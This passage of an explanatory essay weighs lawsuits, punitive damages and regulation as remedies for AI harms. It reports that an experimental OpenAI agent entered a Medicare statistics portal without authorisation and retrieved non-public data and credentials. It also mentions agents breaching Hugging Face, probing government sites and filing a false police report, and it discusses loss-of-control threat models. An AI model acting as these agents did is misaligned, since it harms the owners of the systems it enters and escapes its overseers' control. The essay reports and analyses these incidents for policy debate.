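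Small individual losses also discourage lawsuits. Suppose a chatbot does $20 worth of harm to each of 50 million people. The total is $1 billion, but no lawyer will take a $20 case. American courts allow class actions, in which one suit covers many people with the same complaint, but millions of different quarrels probably have too little in common for a judge to try them together.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the threat of a lawsuit makes a company careful only if it expects victims to sue and has enough money to pay them. Victims often don't sue when each of them loses little, when the injury takes years to appear, or when nobody can tell who caused it. Shavell argued that regulation works better in such cases. State attorneys general can sue in some of them, but only where the company did something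 unlawful, such as misleading its customers.

Lawsuits are poorly suited to slow, systemic harms such as rising inequality, concentrated power and the erosion of trust. This is a problem even for people who are relaxed about AI catastrophes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. But they also write that if AI is a normal technology, these systemic harms matter far more than catastrophic ones.

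### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, was researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent had trouble finding the figures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which summarizes OpenAI's account and press reports. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Then, early on 19 June Australian time, it got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI says the agent did not access any individual's records.

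Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents that a minister released to parliament:

- By 12 August, 54 days after the breach, OpenAI's security team had recorded it. The team was reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs.
- On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
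- The agency's staff found the email the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.
- The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the incident on 23 September. He called it "obviously unacceptable" (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

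Adam Raine's parents could read ChatGPT's messages to their son once they searched his devices. The Australian government had lawyers, money and police, but for almost three months it didn't know there was anything to investigate. OpenAI held most of the evidence and decided when to share it.

A company that controls the evidence also has a large say in when the public starts measuring the correction time, which makes that time easy to misread. OpenAI apologised and announced changes on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). That was five days after the prime minister's statement but more than three months after the breach.

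Outsiders still can't check much of what OpenAI has told them. In its email, the company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. Less than three weeks later, according to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials. There is also some doubt about whether the agent had to break in. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that the website's code had directed visitors to an entry point that required no login. The agent's activity logs might show whether it broke in, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released them when the article appeared. OpenAI gave its fuller public account after that.

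OpenAI deserves some credit for starting the review after one of its models broke into Hugging Face's network in July, and for telling Australia about a breach that Australia might never have found. Evidence can also come from outside the company. Transluce, an outside laboratory, detected agents probing government websites and linked them to OpenAI. But Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI's post does not explain its thresholds for telling victims. A legal duty to report such incidents within a few days would help more here than a right to sue, because victims can't sue over an injury they don't know about.

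The Australian response has been fairly quick since September. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had introduced measures to prevent another breach (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). According to Information Age, the breach has also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

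### When nobody can learn from the failure

Loss of control means AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop or change them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people would have no chance to correct this harm.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers normally learn from failure, but they divide the future into a time before any AI could overpower humanity and a time after one could. Before that point, developers can watch a system fail, study what went wrong and try again. After it, a serious failure would kill the people who would have learned from it. Safety methods developed on weaker systems would therefore have to work the first time on a stronger one, in conditions that nobody could test beforehand. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers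 can't bring back for repairs and which sometimes fails despite years of careful testing.

If they are right, the number of earlier corrections hardly matters, because OpenAI could fix many faults in ChatGPT without testing whether its methods would control a system able to resist them.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They doubt that people would give great power to an unproven system. A system would have to work reliably in less important settings long before that, and one that badly misinterpreted its instructions would fail there. They recommend building resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with harm when it occurs, through policies such as reporting requirements for harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences against cyberattacks.

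The two sides disagree about whether small failures resemble large ones and whether developers will keep unproven systems away from anything important. The Medicare breach is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor on the second point, because an unproven agent that OpenAI had never released reached a real government server during internal training and evaluation. But the failure came early, appears to have done little damage and led to changes, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

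The breach is much weaker evidence about whether small failures resemble large ones. An agent that goes too far while looking up the cost of skin medicines isn't necessarily trying to escape human control, so fixing its behaviour may not show how to fix a system that is trying to escape.

### Charging for a disaster that hasn't happened

Ordinary liability law is also weak protection against catastrophes because no company could pay for the damage. A company with $50 billion can lose no more from a $50 trillion disaster than from a $50 billion one, so the threat of damages gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. Insurance may not solve this. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a stock market filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic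 AI incident.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a role for punitive damages in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a smaller accident that a court can deal with, the court would also award punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took.

Suppose releasing an agent carries a 10% chance of an accident that costs other people $100 million and a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that costs $100 trillion. The expected cost is $10 million for the accident and $100 million for the catastrophe.

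If the developer only has to worry about paying for the accident, it will refuse to spend $50 million on a safety measure that removes both risks, even though the measure would prevent $110 million in expected harm. Weil's approach adds the cost of the larger risk to the accident case. Because the accident has only a one-in-ten chance of happening, the court has to charge ten times the catastrophe's expected cost:

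**punitive damages = expected cost of the catastrophe ÷ chance of the accident = $100 million ÷ 0.1 = $1 billion**

The developer now faces a 10% chance of paying $1.1 billion, an expected cost of $110 million, so the $50 million safety measure becomes good value.

One objection is that nobody knows the chance of catastrophe. The right award is $10 billion if the chance is one in 100,000, but $10 million if it is one in 100 million. Experts' estimates differ by at least that much, and a jury would have to choose among them. Weil's supporters can reply that courts already treat the chance as zero, and that this is probably wrong too.

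American law is also an obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil wants them to drop. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional, and the award in this example is exactly ten times. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), a smoker's case, the court ruled that a jury may not punish a company directly for injuring people outside the lawsuit, which would include all the possible victims of a future catastrophe. A 1993 decision let juries consider the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused, but the potential harm in that case was far smaller.

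Weil's method also depends on smaller accidents happening first. If a system behaves well until it causes a catastrophe, courts never get a smaller case in which to charge the developer for the risk. A developer might also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a large one. If it cut the chance of the accident in the example from 10% to 1%, the court would have to award $10 billion the next time to have the same effect. Few companies could pay that, which is one reason Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance.

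OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for about a month before telling the victim. A company would have much more reason to keep quiet if admitting a minor accident could cost it $1 billion, so the proposal would also need strict reporting duties.

### A suit that asks a court to act first

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a San Francisco court to prevent a catastrophe. The nonprofits are the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and Irreplaceable Education Fund. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) reports that they accuse the companies of knowingly creating technology that poses catastrophic risks to humanity.

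The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies developing or deploying new AI models. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they want the court to find unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
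- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

They also call this conduct a public nuisance, the vague concept that Florida is using against OpenAI.

The nonprofits must first establish standing, the right to bring a case. A private plaintiff can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only after losing money or property because of the practice being challenged. No AI takeover has happened yet, so none has caused such a loss. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threats (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

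That argument has a reasonable chance in California. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's highest court accepted that an organisation can lose money in this sense by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as it isn't just preparing to sue. Federal courts are stricter. The US Supreme Court ruled in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organisation can't gain standing just by spending money to oppose something. That difference may be one reason the nonprofits chose a state court.

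Proving the case looks much harder, because judges generally order a defendant to stop something only when harm is likely, and they weigh that harm against the burden of the order. The nonprofits rely heavily on statements by the companies' own leaders, including Dario Amodei's estimate that there is about a 25% chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" and Elon Musk's warning of "civilization destruction". These statements make it awkward for the companies to dismiss the danger as fantasy, but they are opinions about AI as a whole. A judge would need evidence about what each company is doing and what an order against it would prevent, given that developers outside the court's reach could carry on.

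The nonprofits also cite past incidents: the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, an attempt to hack a university's digital library, and a false report to the Philadelphia police. These are easier to prove than a future catastrophe, but they support a narrower order, such as a ban on testing agents with internet access. A judge who accepted all of this evidence could still refuse to halt the development of new models.

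In September, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* had already reported lawyers' doubts about such suits. But the nonprofits aren't the only plaintiffs seeking to restrict AI development. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the eight states suing OpenAI also want to bar it from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure the models follow human values. Florida has made a similar request.

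Using executives' warnings as evidence could also make executives less willing to give them. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect company lawyers to push for less candour, because a company that describes a danger publicly can't easily deny later that it foresaw it. Tobacco companies kept their scientists' worries private for decades. AI companies have been much more open about catastrophic risks, and the public would be worse off if lawsuits ended that openness. The companies can also defend themselves by arguing that they warned people and tried to reduce the risks.

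AI companies could also face legal trouble for slowing down. A separate suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, according to Bot Mutiny.

The nonprofits' case is at a very early stage, and no court appears to have ruled on standing or any other issue. Meta declined to comment when the nonprofits filed it, and the other companies did not immediately respond.

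### Preparation or false confidence

People who draw hope from the chatbot cases can argue that correcting small harms builds laws, evidence and habits that will help with large ones, even if some AI harms are harder to correct.

There is already some evidence that responding to one AI harm can speed up the response to others. States were able to sue over the Hugging Face breach within about three months, partly because they were already preparing to act against OpenAI over chatbots. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because a more visible one had prompted it to search its records. Legislators could also extend the risk assessments, record-keeping and audits in California's Adam's Law to AI agents.

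OpenAI has also shown that it can pause training of its most capable models. It told reporters that it had done so, according to Claims Journal. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, so it began before Florida asked a court to restrict the company's new models. The pause lasted only eleven days, but the experience may make it easier for the company to pause again.

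Success with small harms may lead people to underestimate large ones. Suppose 1,000 incidents involving AI agents have all ended without a catastrophe. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record is still consistent with a chance of catastrophe as high as about 3 in 1,000 per incident. At that rate, the next 1,000 incidents would have about a 95% chance of including at least one catastrophe. The estimate assumes that future incidents will resemble past ones, which is doubtful if the agents become more capable.

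Leaded petrol shows how a quick response can reassure people too soon. American companies began selling it in 1923. In 1924, several workers who made the lead additive died of acute poisoning, and newspapers covered the deaths widely. Some cities and states banned the fuel, and its makers suspended sales in 1925 while the Surgeon General appointed a committee to investigate.

The committee examined drivers and garage workers for several months and found no good reason to prohibit leaded petrol. It warned that longer use might produce different results and recommended further research. Sales resumed in 1926, manufacturers made the factories safer, and for decades scientists paid by the industry did most of the research. Meanwhile, the fuel exposed millions of children to small amounts of lead, which can impair the developing brain. The correction time was less than a year if measured from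 the workers' deaths to the suspension of sales, but more than 70 years if measured to the national ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles, which took effect in 1996.
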